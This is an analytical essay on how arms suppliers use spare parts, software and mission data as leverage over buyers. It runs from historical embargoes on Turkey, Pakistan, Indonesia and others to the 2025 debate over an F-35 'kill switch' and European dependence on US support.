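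After five years of certification, Pakistan probably rated the chance of a cutoff, p, as low. By 1990 it would have had to give up a capability it largely possessed already to avoid one. The cutoff may also have increased the value, V, that Pakistan placed on the program, because a country that cannot buy modern fighters to match a stronger neighbor has more reason to want a nuclear deterrent.

### Indonesia and East Timor

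Indonesia appears to be the clearest case of a supply cutoff changing what a buyer did. On 30 August 1999 the people of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army responded by killing civilians and burning towns. President Bill Clinton demanded that Indonesia stop the violence or let in an international force. He broke off military cooperation on 9 September and suspended arms sales soon afterward. On 12 September President B. J. Habibie agreed to admit peacekeepers.

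Three days is too short for a lack of spare parts to ground an air force, so any influence the arms suspension had came from what Indonesia expected to happen next. The suspension was also a small part of the pressure. Indonesia was recovering from a financial collapse and depended on loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, both of which signaled that the money was at risk. Habibie had offered the vote himself, so he valued holding East Timor less than his generals did. The army may have taken the suspension as a sign that Washington was serious, but that effect cannot be separated from the effect of the threat to the loans.

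Congress then set further conditions for restoring military aid, including trials for those responsible. This pressure lasted for years but achieved much less. An Indonesian court tried 18 people and convicted six, but higher courts eventually overturned every conviction. In 2003 Indonesia bought its first Russian Sukhoi fighters.

The embargo's military effect was clearest in December 2004, when a tsunami killed well over 100,000 people in the province of Aceh. Only about a third of Indonesia's two dozen C-130 transport aircraft could fly when they were needed to deliver food and medicine. The embargo was not the only cause, because the air force was also short of money. The United States rushed in parts. By November 2005 it wanted Indonesian help against terrorism more than it wanted convictions, and that month it waived the remaining restrictions on military aid, citing its own security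 interests.

### The Afghan air force in 2021

The Afghan air force collapsed faster than any of the other buyers, though nobody was trying to coerce it. In February 2020 the United States promised the Taliban, the insurgents fighting the Afghan government, that it would withdraw its troops and contractors. The contractors did all the maintenance on the air force's Black Hawk helicopters and C-130 transports. American advisers had warned that without contractors, no type of Afghan aircraft would stay effective in combat for more than a few months.

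The US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported that 77% of the Black Hawks were ready to fly in April and May 2021, and 39% in June. As support for the aircraft fell, the army needed them more, because Taliban advances had cut roads and it relied on helicopters for supplies and evacuation. Crews flew well past the hours at which the aircraft were due for servicing. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

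Iran had survived a similar loss of American technicians because it had a stock of parts and its own mechanics, and it rationed flying. The Afghan air force had none of these advantages, and the war was reaching every province. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, it had more failures per aircraft each month and could repair a smaller share of them.

Lost maintenance was only one reason for the Afghan government's defeat. American air strikes had also become rarer, and many Afghan soldiers stopped fighting once they concluded that their government had been abandoned. In National Security Journal's *Europe Really Does Fear the Mythical F-35 Fighter ‘Kill-Switch’*, the political scientist Andrew Latham calls the grounding of the fleet a by-product of withdrawal from a failing client state. No concession by the Afghan government would have kept the contractors there, so their departure gave the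 United States no leverage despite the enormous harm it did. Other buyers could still learn from the defeat how quickly a force that relies on foreign maintenance can fail.

### Buyers that changed suppliers

In the spring of 1967, President Charles de Gaulle of France warned Israel not to start a war with its neighbors. At the beginning of June he suspended arms deliveries, including 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had ordered. Israel attacked on 5 June and won in six days with the French aircraft it already had, before a shortage of parts could matter. Israel afterward bought American fighters and built its own versions of the Mirage, and France lost a major customer.

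The Soviet Union pressured Egypt more gradually. After the October 1973 war, President Anwar Sadat moved closer to Washington, and Moscow restricted weapons and spare parts and refused to ease Egypt's debts. Egypt asked India for parts for its Soviet-designed MiG fighters, but Moscow objected and India declined. China sent some engines. In March 1976 Sadat ended Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, and he later obtained American aircraft. The pressure hastened the break that Moscow wanted to prevent, though Egypt's air force suffered for years while it changed suppliers.

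Venezuela bought 24 F-16s in the 1980s. As relations with President Hugo Chávez worsened, the United States obstructed parts and upgrades, and in May 2006 it banned all arms sales because it judged that Venezuela was not cooperating against terrorism. Chávez did not change his foreign policy. He threatened to transfer the F-16s to another country and bought 24 Russian Su-30 fighters that year. In September 2025 American officials reported that Venezuelan F-16s had flown close to a US destroyer, so at least two still worked 19 years after the ban.

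Israel, Egypt and Venezuela each found a rival power willing to sell them a whole new fleet, which Iran could not do during its war with Iraq.

### Counting successes and failures

A handful of famous cases may be misleading, so researchers have also looked for patterns in larger samples. The largest collection of individual American attempts is in *Arms as Influence*, the 1994 study by John Sislin. He coded each attempt as a success or a failure and used logit analysis, a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. An attempt did better if

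- the United States offered a promise or a reward;
- the aim was to change the buyer's foreign policy;
- the buyer had a civilian government;
- the United States supplied a larger share of the buyer's arms;
- it took place in the first half of the Cold War.

Turkey in 1975 had a civilian government and very high dependence, and the dispute concerned foreign policy, all of which tend to favor the supplier. Congress's leverage was probably weakened because it used punishment instead of reward and acted in the later part of the Cold War. These tendencies across many cases cannot forecast a single one, but Turkey shows that even very high dependence can give a supplier little leverage.

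According to the Cato Institute's *Risky Business*, Sislin counted 80 of the 191 attempts as successes, or 42%. The Cato Institute, which argues for fewer arms sales, objects that 30 of the successes were simply transactions. The United States used arms to pay for military bases in 20 cases and for raw materials in five, and in five more it encouraged countries to buy more American weapons. Without those 30 cases, the success rate falls to 31%.

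That adjustment probably goes too far. The figure of 31% comes from removing the 30 successes from both totals, which leaves 50 successes in 161 attempts. If any attempts to buy bases or materials failed, they are still among the 161. A fair comparison would remove every attempt of that kind, successful or not, and would give a rate of at least 31%. The objection still matters here, because a government that leases out a base in return for aircraft has made a deal, which is little evidence of whether it would give up a war to keep its spare parts.

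Sislin's count also covers only direct influence. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes bargaining power from structural and hegemonic power. Counting the demands that buyers met or refused can measure bargaining power, but it can miss a supplier's influence over a buyer that plans its forces around that supplier for 30 years and may never receive a demand.

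In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li compared the amount of military aid that governments received between 1990 and 2004 with how cooperatively they behaved toward the United States. They measured cooperation using events data, which are coded records of what governments say and do to each other, and controlled for how similar each government's preferences already were to Washington's.

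With limited exceptions, more aid was associated with less cooperation. Sullivan writes in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, her summary of the study, that governments receiving aid also cooperated less than those receiving none. The United States did not use aid to reward cooperation or punish its absence either. Aid often rose when a government became less cooperative and tended to fall when it became more cooperative.

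Sullivan and her colleagues tested three theories: that aid buys influence, that governments defy a powerful patron to avoid looking like its puppets, and that large amounts of aid are a sign that the United States needs something from the recipient, and the recipient knows it. Their results best fitted the third, which they call reverse leverage. *Looking For Leverage*, a study of American security ties in Africa, similarly finds that African leaders bargained with bases, intelligence sharing and joint operations, and got more aid and milder American criticism of their domestic policies in return.

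Turkey's closure of the listening posts and Pakistan's recovery of its F-16 supply after 2001 both look like reverse leverage. But the 2011 study measured aid in general, and a government that takes aid money for granted can still fear losing its spare parts. Washington may also give more aid to governments it expects to be difficult. The study used models in which aid and cooperation affect each other to account for this, but those models depend on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with this kind of data.

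### Threats that leave no embargo to count

If a buyer complies when its supplier threatens a cutoff, there is no cutoff and often no public record. Suppose suppliers make 100 threats. Forty buyers comply at once, the suppliers cut off the other 60, and six of those comply later. A historian who studies only the cutoffs will find six successes in 60 cases, or 10%, even though 46 of the 100 threats succeeded.

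The embargoes that do occur are a poor sample for judging supplier leverage, because a buyer that defies a threat has already decided that the conduct is worth more to it than the expected harm. A cutoff will then succeed mainly when the buyer has misjudged something, for example by assuming that the supplier was bluffing or that its own stocks would last longer. Fearon (1994) similarly argues in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* that governments take account of the power and interests they can observe before an international crisis starts, so the crises that happen are not a random selection of disputes.

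Turkey threatened to invade Cyprus in 1964 and again in 1967, and the Pentagon history credits President Lyndon Johnson's pressure and mediation with averting war both times. In 1964 Johnson warned Turkey that NATO might not defend it if the Soviet Union intervened, and that it could not use American-supplied weapons for an invasion. A list of embargoes includes the failed one of 1975 but not this apparent success. The warning about the Soviet Union probably frightened Turkey more than the restriction on weapons, though, so the success can't be attributed to supply leverage alone.

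Some cutoffs are secret. During Turkey's second offensive in August 1974, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, ordered officials to delay aircraft deliveries by several days and blame technical problems. A disguised delay may limit what a buyer can do, but it is a weak way to change the buyer's mind, because the buyer may not realize the supplier is demanding anything.

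Some successes may go unrecorded, but the recorded success rate could also overstate suppliers' leverage. Suppliers may avoid making threats they expect to fail, and some buyers that seem to give way would have done the same thing without a threat. Sislin's sample is better than a list of embargoes because it includes promises and threats, but he could count only the attempts that left evidence. The cases here show that buyers often withstand a cutoff once it begins, but not how often the fear of one has kept a buyer from defying its supplier.

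### F-35 parts for Israel

A supplier that makes only part of a weapon may also be unable to cut off one buyer without cutting off the others. British companies make about 15% of every F-35, according to Middle East Eye. Many of their components go into the Global Spares Pool, a stock shared by all the countries that fly the aircraft, including Israel. Britain can decide whether to send a part to the pool but cannot control which country receives it.

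On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licenses for Israel after assessing that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law in Gaza. It stopped F-35 parts going directly to Israel but exempted parts going to the F-35 program's global pool, an exception known as the F-35 carve-out. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, went to court to overturn it.

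The British government argued that it could keep its F-35 parts from Israel only by withholding them from the shared pool, which would disrupt supplies to every other operator. According to Arab News' *UK court rejects NGO’s case over F-35 parts to Israel*, it said that this would affect international security and undermine American confidence in Britain. TRT World's *No rights concerns can stop UK from supplying F-35 parts to Israel* reports that the government also argued a halt would weaken NATO's air defenses, particularly against Russia.

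The High Court rejected Al-Haq's claim on 30 June 2025. JURIST's *UK High Court allows continued export of jet fighter components to Israel* (2025) describes a 72-page judgment, and International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* reports that the judges dismissed all 13 grounds. They declined to examine the government's assessment of the risk of genocide or to decide whether the carve-out complied with international law. Arab News' *Palestinian NGO cannot appeal UK court ruling over F-35 parts to Israel* quotes them as saying the minister faced a "blunt choice" between accepting the carve-out and leaving the F-35 program.

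On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal (2025) refused Al-Haq permission to appeal. GLAN, the legal group that worked with Al-Haq, says in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* (2025) that this ended the challenge in the British courts. GLAN stresses that the judges did not find the carve-out compatible with humanitarian law. They held that the question was not for a court to decide. Al-Haq adds that ministers made the carve-out entirely outside their normal licensing policy.

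The critics' strongest objection to the government's reasoning is in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* (2025), by CAAT, a group that campaigns against the arms trade. It says that ministers can name no level of Israeli violations that would outweigh the needs of the program. If that is true, Britain has given up its ability to use these parts to influence Israel, because Israel knows that nothing it does will stop the supply (p is zero in the earlier notation).

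The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for F-35 parts at Woensdrecht. In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the government to stop exporting parts from there to Israel. In July 2024 a lower court refused to extend the order to parts sent to other countries, such as the United States, that might pass them on to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 3 October 2025 that the appeals court should have let the government assess the risk. It gave ministers six weeks to reconsider the export license and kept the ban in force in the meantime.

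The Dutch ban closed one route for F-35 parts to Israel, but the United States could send them by another. The ban evidently did not ground Israel's F-35s, because Israel used them heavily against Iran in June 2025, 16 months after the ban began. A small supplier can therefore withhold parts narrowly, which has little effect on the intended buyer, or broadly, which harms its allies and its own place in the program. The United States does not face the same choice because it leads the program.

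### Whether the United States almost never cuts off an ally

Latham argues that the United States has "no tradition of weaponizing its control" over advanced weapons against its closest allies. He points out that it kept supporting British and French equipment during the Suez crisis of 1956, even though it strongly opposed their invasion of Egypt. He treats Turkey as the only exception, Iran as the result of a complete breakdown in relations, and Afghanistan as irrelevant to any quarrel with Europe.

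The claim largely holds when defined that narrowly. Neither Pakistan nor Indonesia was a NATO ally when the United States cut it off, and Venezuela was not a friendly country. But Latham underrates the Turkish embargo when he calls it short-lived and says that Congress was grandstanding. The embargo lasted more than three and a half years, although Congress eased it after eight months. Some of its supporters wanted to coerce Turkey. Senator Thomas Eagleton said he hoped the impact would be severe enough to force concessions. Turkey's experience also shows that an ally may be cut off even when the president is on its side.

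The claim looks weaker if it includes other kinds of support. After Greek officers seized power in 1967, the United States withheld heavy weapons from Greece, also a NATO member, for about three years. In 1973 Britain refused to let American reconnaissance aircraft use its bases to monitor the ceasefire between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Kissinger responded by briefly restricting the intelligence that the United States shared with Britain, one of its closest allies.

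A low number of past cutoffs is also limited evidence about future ones. Few allies have defied Washington on something it considered vital, and those that gave way quietly do not appear in the record. Europeans fear that a future president will want different things from allies, and the number of cutoffs under earlier presidents cannot show whether they are right.

In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing to put pressure on Ukraine. On 11 March Ukraine said it would accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored the aid and intelligence. Ukraine was a friendly country but not a treaty ally, and it conceded fairly little because the ceasefire also needed Russia's agreement. But under daily attack, it could not wait out the loss of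 intelligence as an air force in peacetime can wait for parts, and it gave way in about a week.

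## Mission data, software updates and the F-35 kill switch claim

In March 2025, as the United States withheld aid and intelligence from Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether it could also switch off the F-35s its allies had bought. More than 1,100 F-35s were then in service with 16 armed forces, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). An F-35 needs American data, software and parts throughout its life, so the United States could make the aircraft much less useful by withholding them. No public evidence has emerged of a hidden command that would disable it.

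People in this dispute use the word "software" for several things. The aircraft's programs, more than eight million lines of code, run its sensors, displays and weapons. The mission data file gives those programs facts about the radars and missiles in a region. The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) and the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which is replacing it, are ground networks for maintenance, parts and mission planning.

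### How a mission data file is made

An F-35 identifies a distant radar by comparing the signal it receives with entries in its mission data file. This lets the pilot know what is in the area while the aircraft emits few signals that could reveal it. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist, calls the file the F-35's "electronic battle manual". The file also helps plot the "blue line", a route into enemy territory that keeps the aircraft as hard to detect as possible. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an analysis for the defense site The War Zone (TWZ), explain that the route accounts for enemy air defenses, the F-35's stealth and the reach of its sensors and weapons.

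F-35s and other aircraft collect signals in flight, and after they land their crews send the data to reprogramming centers in the United States. Engineers there look for signals that have changed. If a change is significant enough, they rework the mission data file and send it back to the squadrons. Colonel Larry Fenner, then commander of the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, described this cycle in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

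Engineers test the mission data file on real equipment before a squadron receives it. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes a laboratory containing the aircraft's electronic warfare equipment. Simulators feed this equipment the signals of enemy radars while a central computer runs the scenario. Staff watch the screens a pilot would see, and other computers record the results.

Ground crews load the finished mission data file from a portable hard drive before a flight, according to The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US* (2020). Pilots report how well the file worked, and engineers use their reports to improve the next version. Because crews load the file from a drive, an F-35 shouldn't need a live connection to the United States to keep using a file its air force already has.

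The Air Force used to revise these files once or twice a year, and it set up Fenner's wing in 2021 partly to speed up the work. Fenner declined to say how long a revision now takes. According to a Navy press release, the squadron serving American forces halved the time it takes to produce the files for Marine Corps F-35s, saving "days". This suggests that a revision can take days or weeks.

### The foreign laboratories in Florida

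America's allies do much of their own mission data work, but at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Aronson writes that US policy requires mission data files to be developed in the United States. According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, partner countries may not run independent tests outside the continental United States, and American citizens must perform certain functions to protect the technology. The countries that use the service pay its full cost.

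The F-35 Partner Support Complex was the American unit in charge until 11 May 2026, when the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron took over, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026). Mid Bay News' *Why Eglin’s New Warfare Squadron Matters Worldwide* (2026) reports that some countries place their own people in the production and testing teams, while others receive finished files.

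Britain and Australia have the most staff of any foreign customers. Before the 2026 reorganization, the wing listed 40 British and 20 Australian military staff at the laboratory they share with Canada, alongside 30 Americans. Norway and Italy shared another laboratory, with 15 staff of their own and 35 Americans. A third laboratory served all the other foreign customers and had 40 Americans and no listed foreign staff.

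In April 2024 the British and Australian teams became two squadrons, both numbered 80. Janes reports that the laboratory allows its member countries to reprogram mission data quickly for "sovereign missions", and Australian Aviation's *RAAF welcomes back No. 80 Squadron in reformation ceremony* quotes a description of the team as "autonomous" in how it works. But Commander Chris Wilcox, who led the British squadron, said its success would not be possible without American support (King, 2024, *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission*). These claims are compatible, because a British team can decide what a British file should contain and still need permission to enter an American base to make it.

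Italy took years to learn to produce mission data files. Its first team member arrived at Eglin in 2017, and the US Air Force announced Italy's first complete file in December 2022. The head of the Italian team said the job would have taken much longer without American training. Norway began with a finished file, which the American unit delivered in October 2017, days before the first F-35s arrived in the country, as Risma reports in *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway*.

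When the laboratory for Norway and Italy was formally accepted in 2021, the F-35 Joint Program Office described the lab's purpose as developing and testing "sovereign mission data" (*Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted*, 2021). Here "sovereign" seems to mean that a country controls the contents of its mission data file, not that it can make the file at home.

### ALIS, ODIN and the supply of parts

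ALIS connects F-35 squadrons through a chain of servers. Each squadron's server exchanges data with a server for its country, and the national servers send data to a single global server, which handles orders for spare parts and tracks how reliable the parts are. Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016) describes this arrangement, which replaced several stand-alone systems that older aircraft used.

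The design worried American auditors long before any European dispute. *F-35 Sustainment* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the risks of relying on one central logistics system. Users told the auditors that there was no backup and that a failure of the main servers could take the whole fleet offline. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, then head of the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the program for all its members, denied that a lost connection could ground the aircraft.

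Air Force General Ellen Pawlikowski compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. Mechanics could refuel an F-35 and fit a part they already had without ALIS, but they would eventually have to record the repair in the system so that the supply chain could replace the part. ALIS could not physically keep an aircraft on the ground. In 2020 GAO reported that squadron leaders had sometimes flown an F-35 when ALIS signaled not to, accepting the risk themselves. The Aviationist adds that neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the aircraft's operational controls.

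ODIN should be faster and easier to move than ALIS. Its servers fit in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, while an ALIS server could weigh more than 800 pounds. Edwards Air Force Base announced that all new American and foreign squadrons would receive the new hardware. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that ODIN kept ALIS's squadron, national and central levels, and that the new hardware was still running ALIS software when assessed.

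The transition continued in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) describes a $47.6 million order for work on both systems, due to finish that December. Under the plan, Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, helps supply ODIN's hardware, and the US government writes its software, partly so that the military keeps control. A foreign operator would then depend less on the company and more on the US government.

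Updates to the aircraft's own software also come from the United States. A buyer that did not receive them would go without the new equipment and weapons in Block 4, a large upgrade package.

Parts are harder to replace than data. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney hold important rights to the technical data and can limit what maintenance others perform. Trevithick and Rogoway report that manufacturers seal many components, especially those containing critical electronics, to comply with export controls. Foreign operators must send these parts to designated facilities for repair. Maintaining the stealth coating also takes special equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* notes that even the American military lacks some of the data it would need to repair the aircraft on its own.

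### What each partner can do alone

Israel has by far the most freedom of any F-35 operator. Trevithick and Rogoway write that it alone negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software on them and do depot maintenance independently. The resulting Israeli version is the F-35I.

The Aviationist goes further, saying that Israel may run a "fully independent system", which is too strong if it refers to everything the aircraft needs. Israel still gets spare parts from abroad, though it seems to have some additional sources. The Spectrum Warfare Wing also lists Israel among the countries paying for mission data support at Eglin. The listing does not show how much of that support Israel uses, but it suggests that the Israeli exception is narrower for mission data than for maintenance.

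| Operator | Mission data | Other capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 40 staff at Eglin, in a team of 90 | Makes many F-35 components |
| Australia | 20 staff in the same team | Has its own contract with Lockheed Martin for operational support |
| Norway | 7 staff at Eglin, in a team of 50 | Does maintenance at home and is building another facility |
| Italy | 8 staff in the same team; can make its own file there | Has an F-35 production line |
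| Israel | On the list of countries Eglin supports | Can install its own software and do depot maintenance |

The staff numbers predate the 2026 reorganization. Domestic capacity is also easy to overestimate, because an assembly line cannot run without foreign parts, and workers at a maintenance hangar may be unable to open a sealed component.

Allies can help one another to some extent. U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *U.S., Norway conduct first F-35 cross-service maintenance* describes an exchange in which Norwegian crews refueled and relaunched American F-35s. The Norwegian government's *Norway unveils its first new super missile, JSM* says that a new facility at Rygge Air Base should strengthen national readiness and build expertise. If Washington cut off only Norway, other European operators would have the skills to service Norwegian F-35s, but they might hesitate to share controlled parts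 because the United States could cut them off too.

### How a fleet would decline after a cutoff

If the United States cut off one F-35 operator completely and without warning, it would stop shipping and repairing parts, withhold new software and mission data, disconnect the operator from the global server and send the operator's staff home from Eglin. The operator would still have its aircraft, trained crews, a stock of spares and the last mission data file it had received. No country with an F-35 fleet in service has been cut off this way, so any timeline of the effects combines known technical facts with judgment.

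| Time after the cutoff | Documented | Estimated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Crews can fuel and fly the aircraft and fit parts they already hold. | The existing mission data file still works. |
| About a month | In 2016 the Pentagon expected the fleet to manage up to 30 days without an ALIS connection. | Mechanics turn to manual records. In a war, the file already lacks some new enemy signals. |
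| Several months and beyond | Sealed components need repair at designated facilities. | Fewer aircraft can fly, and they are more vulnerable on difficult missions. |

The 30-day figure in the table is easy to misread. Government Executive's *F-35 Will Fly Despite Auditor's Fleet-Grounding Warning* (2016) reports that Bogdan expected the aircraft to fly without ALIS for at least 30 days, whereas the Pentagon told the GAO that they could do so for up to 30. Both estimates are ten years old and concern a technical failure, with everyone involved trying to restore the connection.

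A Lockheed Martin manager told Defense News that a squadron could work alone and store its data for about 30 days without reaching its own country's server. A political cutoff would more likely break the connection between the national server and the global one. The squadron could still exchange data with the national server, so it might manage ordinary flying for longer than 30 days. But from the first day it would lose the usual way to order parts, and an aircraft that needed a part the country did not have would stay on the ground.

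A mission data file goes out of date faster when the enemy changes its radar signals more often. In a hypothetical example, a file describes 200 signals, and in peacetime an enemy changes four of them a year. Three months after the supplier cuts off updates, about one entry is out of date. If the enemy changes four different signals every week during a war, 52 entries, or 26%, are out of date after three months. Real entries are not equally important, and one new missile radar could matter more than dozens of old ones. Sweetman says that updates during a conflict are "rapid and frequent", so losing them would affect an operator at war much sooner than one patrolling its own airspace.

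The United States could also block an operator's access to satellite communications, which Trevithick and Rogoway mention as a possible further step. This would immediately make the F-35 less useful, but it would do so by cutting off a separate service, which would affect other aircraft too.

The shortage of parts would grow more slowly. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, workshops that repaired 40% of failures kept half the aircraft flying for about 23 months after the spares ran out. If sealed components cut that share to 10%, the fleet would lose 4.5% of its aircraft a month and halve in about 15 months. These figures are not forecasts for the F-35, but they show why the right and ability to repair parts at home matter.

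Published information about spare parts stocks gives little indication of how long a foreign air force could hold out without resupply. The Pentagon itself has no official record of more than 17,000 F-35 parts worth at least $1.3 billion, according to D'Urso (2026), in *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*. A foreign air force may know its own stock better, but it has no reason to publish how long that stock would last.

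Analysts agree more on whether an F-35 fleet would deteriorate after a cutoff than on how fast, and none of those cited here gives a figure in months. Trevithick and Rogoway expect a fleet to start becoming unusable "quickly", with the remaining aircraft badly degraded. The Aviationist stresses that the F-35 would stay flyable, though its maintenance would become far more complex. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British defense think tank RUSI, writes in its *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that a cutoff could cause rapid degradation and "ultimately render a fleet non-viable".

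Iran's F-14s kept flying for decades longer than the CIA forecast, which is a reason for caution about predicting that an F-35 fleet would quickly collapse without U.S. support. But Iran needed only one or two F-14s to scare off an Iraqi formation. A few F-35s with outdated mission data would be much less useful to a European air force that bought them to penetrate modern Russian air defenses.

### The dispute of March 2025

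Claims that the F-35 has a kill switch were already circulating when the United States decided to withhold intelligence from Ukraine. An article on Lockheed Martin's site traces the story to an unsubstantiated rumor on social media. The decision made the story seem more plausible because it showed a change in Washington's behavior, though nothing new had been discovered about the aircraft.

A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defense electronics company, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumor, but that grounding the aircraft through the mission planning system would be much easier. Germany had not yet received any of the F-35s it had ordered. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, told Bild that Germany might consider canceling the order if the United States restricted German F-35s as it had Ukraine's F-16s. His concern was about how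 Washington would act, and it applied whether or not a kill switch existed.

Denmark was flying the F-35 while President Trump was demanding Greenland, a Danish territory. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defense committee, wrote on social media that he regretted his part in choosing the aircraft. He argued that the United States could disable the fleet by withholding spare parts, and that Denmark could not simply accept American assurances. He did not claim to know whether the aircraft had a kill switch.

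Officials responded to the claim over about two weeks. On 5 March General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defense, said that "we have no indication" that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. He pointed out that the aircraft was not remote-controlled and that its parts circulated among the countries using it. Two days later the Swiss defense ministry went further and said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. It also said that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defense.

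Switzerland's answer concerned permission and remote control. Even if a country is free to use a fighter whenever it likes, the fighter can stop working after a long enough cutoff. Vansina's mention of parts moving between countries had a similar weakness, since the United States might be able to interrupt their movement.

On 8 March Lockheed Martin emailed journalists about the rumors and directed them to the Swiss and Belgian rebuttals. The Joint Program Office initially avoided the subject. When TWZ asked how the United States might disconnect a country from the program, the office replied that established agreements gave all operators "the necessary capabilities to sustain and operate their aircraft effectively".

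It answered more directly on 18 March, saying "There is no kill switch" and repeating the sentence about established agreements, as Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* records. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the statement came after two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their future fighters. Defense Mirror's *Pentagon Denies Existence of ‘Kill Switch’ in F-35 Fighter Jets* (2025) reports that Lockheed Martin also issued its own denial.

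### Why a denial could not settle the matter

Buyers can do little to check the denial. Most operators cannot test the F-35 independently outside the United States, and much of the program is highly classified. Even a country with access to part of the software would struggle to prove that millions of lines of code contained no hidden command. The American government would presumably deny having such a command whether or not it existed, so its denial is limited evidence.

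How far the lack of evidence should reassure a buyer depends on whether somebody would probably have found the switch. Suppose a defense ministry starts by thinking that there is a 20% chance of one. If a real switch would have had only a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the fact that none has done so lowers the ministry's estimate to about 18%. If the chance of discovery was 80%, the estimate falls to about 5%. (The example assumes that nobody would "discover" a switch that does not exist.)

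There is reason to think a kill switch would be hard to keep secret, since many companies and governments work on the F-35 and Israel has installed its own software. Disclosure would also do great harm to American arms sales. But few outsiders can examine the whole aircraft, so the chance of discovery is hard to estimate. No kill switch is publicly known, but that does not prove that none exists.

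Operators also keep accepting new software, so a truthful denial of a kill switch in 2025 could not rule out a future government adding one in a later release. An operator could refuse the release, but it would give up improvements to avoid a danger it could not confirm.

Trevithick and Rogoway also discuss the possibility that someone could use ALIS or ODIN to feed in false information or disrupt some operations. They describe this mainly as a cyberattack risk. They do not establish that the United States could do it deliberately to an ally, and doing so would break its contracts and might endanger the rest of the F-35 fleet. Several foreign operators have worked on firewalls to protect their data within the network.

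TWZ and RUSI considered ordinary dependence on US support a more important problem than a possible kill switch because recognizing it requires no speculation about hidden code. Washington can already refuse to ship parts or withhold mission data files. It can do so gradually and resume support if the buyer gives way. Using a secret command to disable an ally's aircraft would reveal that the command exists and frighten every other customer.

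A kill switch would still act faster than a parts cutoff. Losing parts does little harm in a two-week war, but a command that grounded the fleet on the first morning would do a great deal. TWZ and RUSI are therefore most persuasive about a long dispute or a long war. Whether a switch exists matters more to a country that expects to fight for only a few days.

### Whether mutual dependence protects buyers

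European companies help make the F-35, so cutting off a European buyer could also hurt the United States. FlightGlobal's *The last globalized fighter* notes that six European countries that Trump had threatened with tariffs over Greenland were F-35 customers and took part in its supply chain. If Washington cut off one of them and that country withheld parts in return, American squadrons might run short too.

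Retaliation through the shared pool would be as hard to target as Britain's suspension of parts for Israel, and the retaliating country's own companies would lose business. The United States could look for another manufacturer, though probably not quickly. A country's protection therefore depends on how hard its parts are to replace, which a figure such as Britain's 15% share of each aircraft does not show.

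Turkey had this kind of role in the program and was expelled anyway. In 2017 Eglin's unit was responsible for programming Turkey's mission data, and Turkish companies were major F-35 suppliers. Two years later the United States removed Turkey from the program, mainly because it had bought the Russian S-400 air defense system. Turkey could not take delivery of F-35s it had already paid for, and the program gradually replaced its Turkish suppliers. Washington feared that operating the two systems together would expose the F-35's secrets, so the expulsion was partly a security measure. It also showed that Washington was willing to lose an established supplier.

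Turkey kept the S-400s. The United States withheld new aircraft, as it had with Pakistan's undelivered F-16s, but did not disable an existing fleet. The case is therefore poor evidence of how an air force that already relied on the F-35 would respond.

American exporters could also lose many sales if the United States cut off a buyer. Lockheed Martin expected about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035. The risk of losing such sales makes a cutoff less likely, but that protection weakens once most other customers have bought their aircraft.

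Buyers have some bargaining power. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, reported that two partners had once threatened to leave because of serious problems with the aircraft, according to US Defense Department documents. Both stayed, and such a threat becomes less convincing as a country retires its older fighters. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to create a credible force without the F-35.

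### Dependence beyond the F-35

Bronk argues that Europeans have bigger problems than their F-35 software. Most European NATO members rely on American forces to attack enemy air defenses, coordinate operations and resupply munitions in a major war. If Russia attacked and Washington refused to fight and also tried to stop an ally from defending itself, the state of that ally's F-35s would be only one part of a much larger disaster. He recommends that European governments first acquire the capabilities only the United States now provides, and keep buying F-35s where no effective alternative exists.

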